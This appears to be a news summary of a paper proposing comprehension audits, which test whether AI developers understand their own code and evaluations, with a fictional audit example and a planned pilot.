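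Bodkin and colleagues have indirect evidence that people are paying less attention. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from prominent AI developers. In human-reviewed changes with no sign of AI use, human comments per thousand lines fell by 54 per cent between early 2024 and June 2026. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was 64 per cent below the early 2024 level. Reviewers may have become less careful, but they may also have had less to say about longer or cleaner code. The paper cites more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI understood a new programming library less well.

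The paper gives a fictional example of what an audit could find. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any test that stops early. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the code instead replaces missing scores with the median of the completed tests. An unfinished test could therefore rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

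The auditor could catch this mistake because they could compare the leader's answer with the code. An auditor could similarly test whether people had understood the text z, but not whether it was true. A team that had learned the false rule that all huskies have blue eyes could explain the guide perfectly and pass. In another of the paper's examples, a team dismisses an odd result for a poor reason but still passes, because the engineer can explain what they did and recognises the weakness when questioned. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate a lack of understanding from errors of scientific judgement.

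Comprehension audits have no track record yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find any. The pilot could address this by giving some volunteers an explanation with a planted error, much as OpenAI planted bugs to test CriticGPT, and recording how often the auditors noticed.
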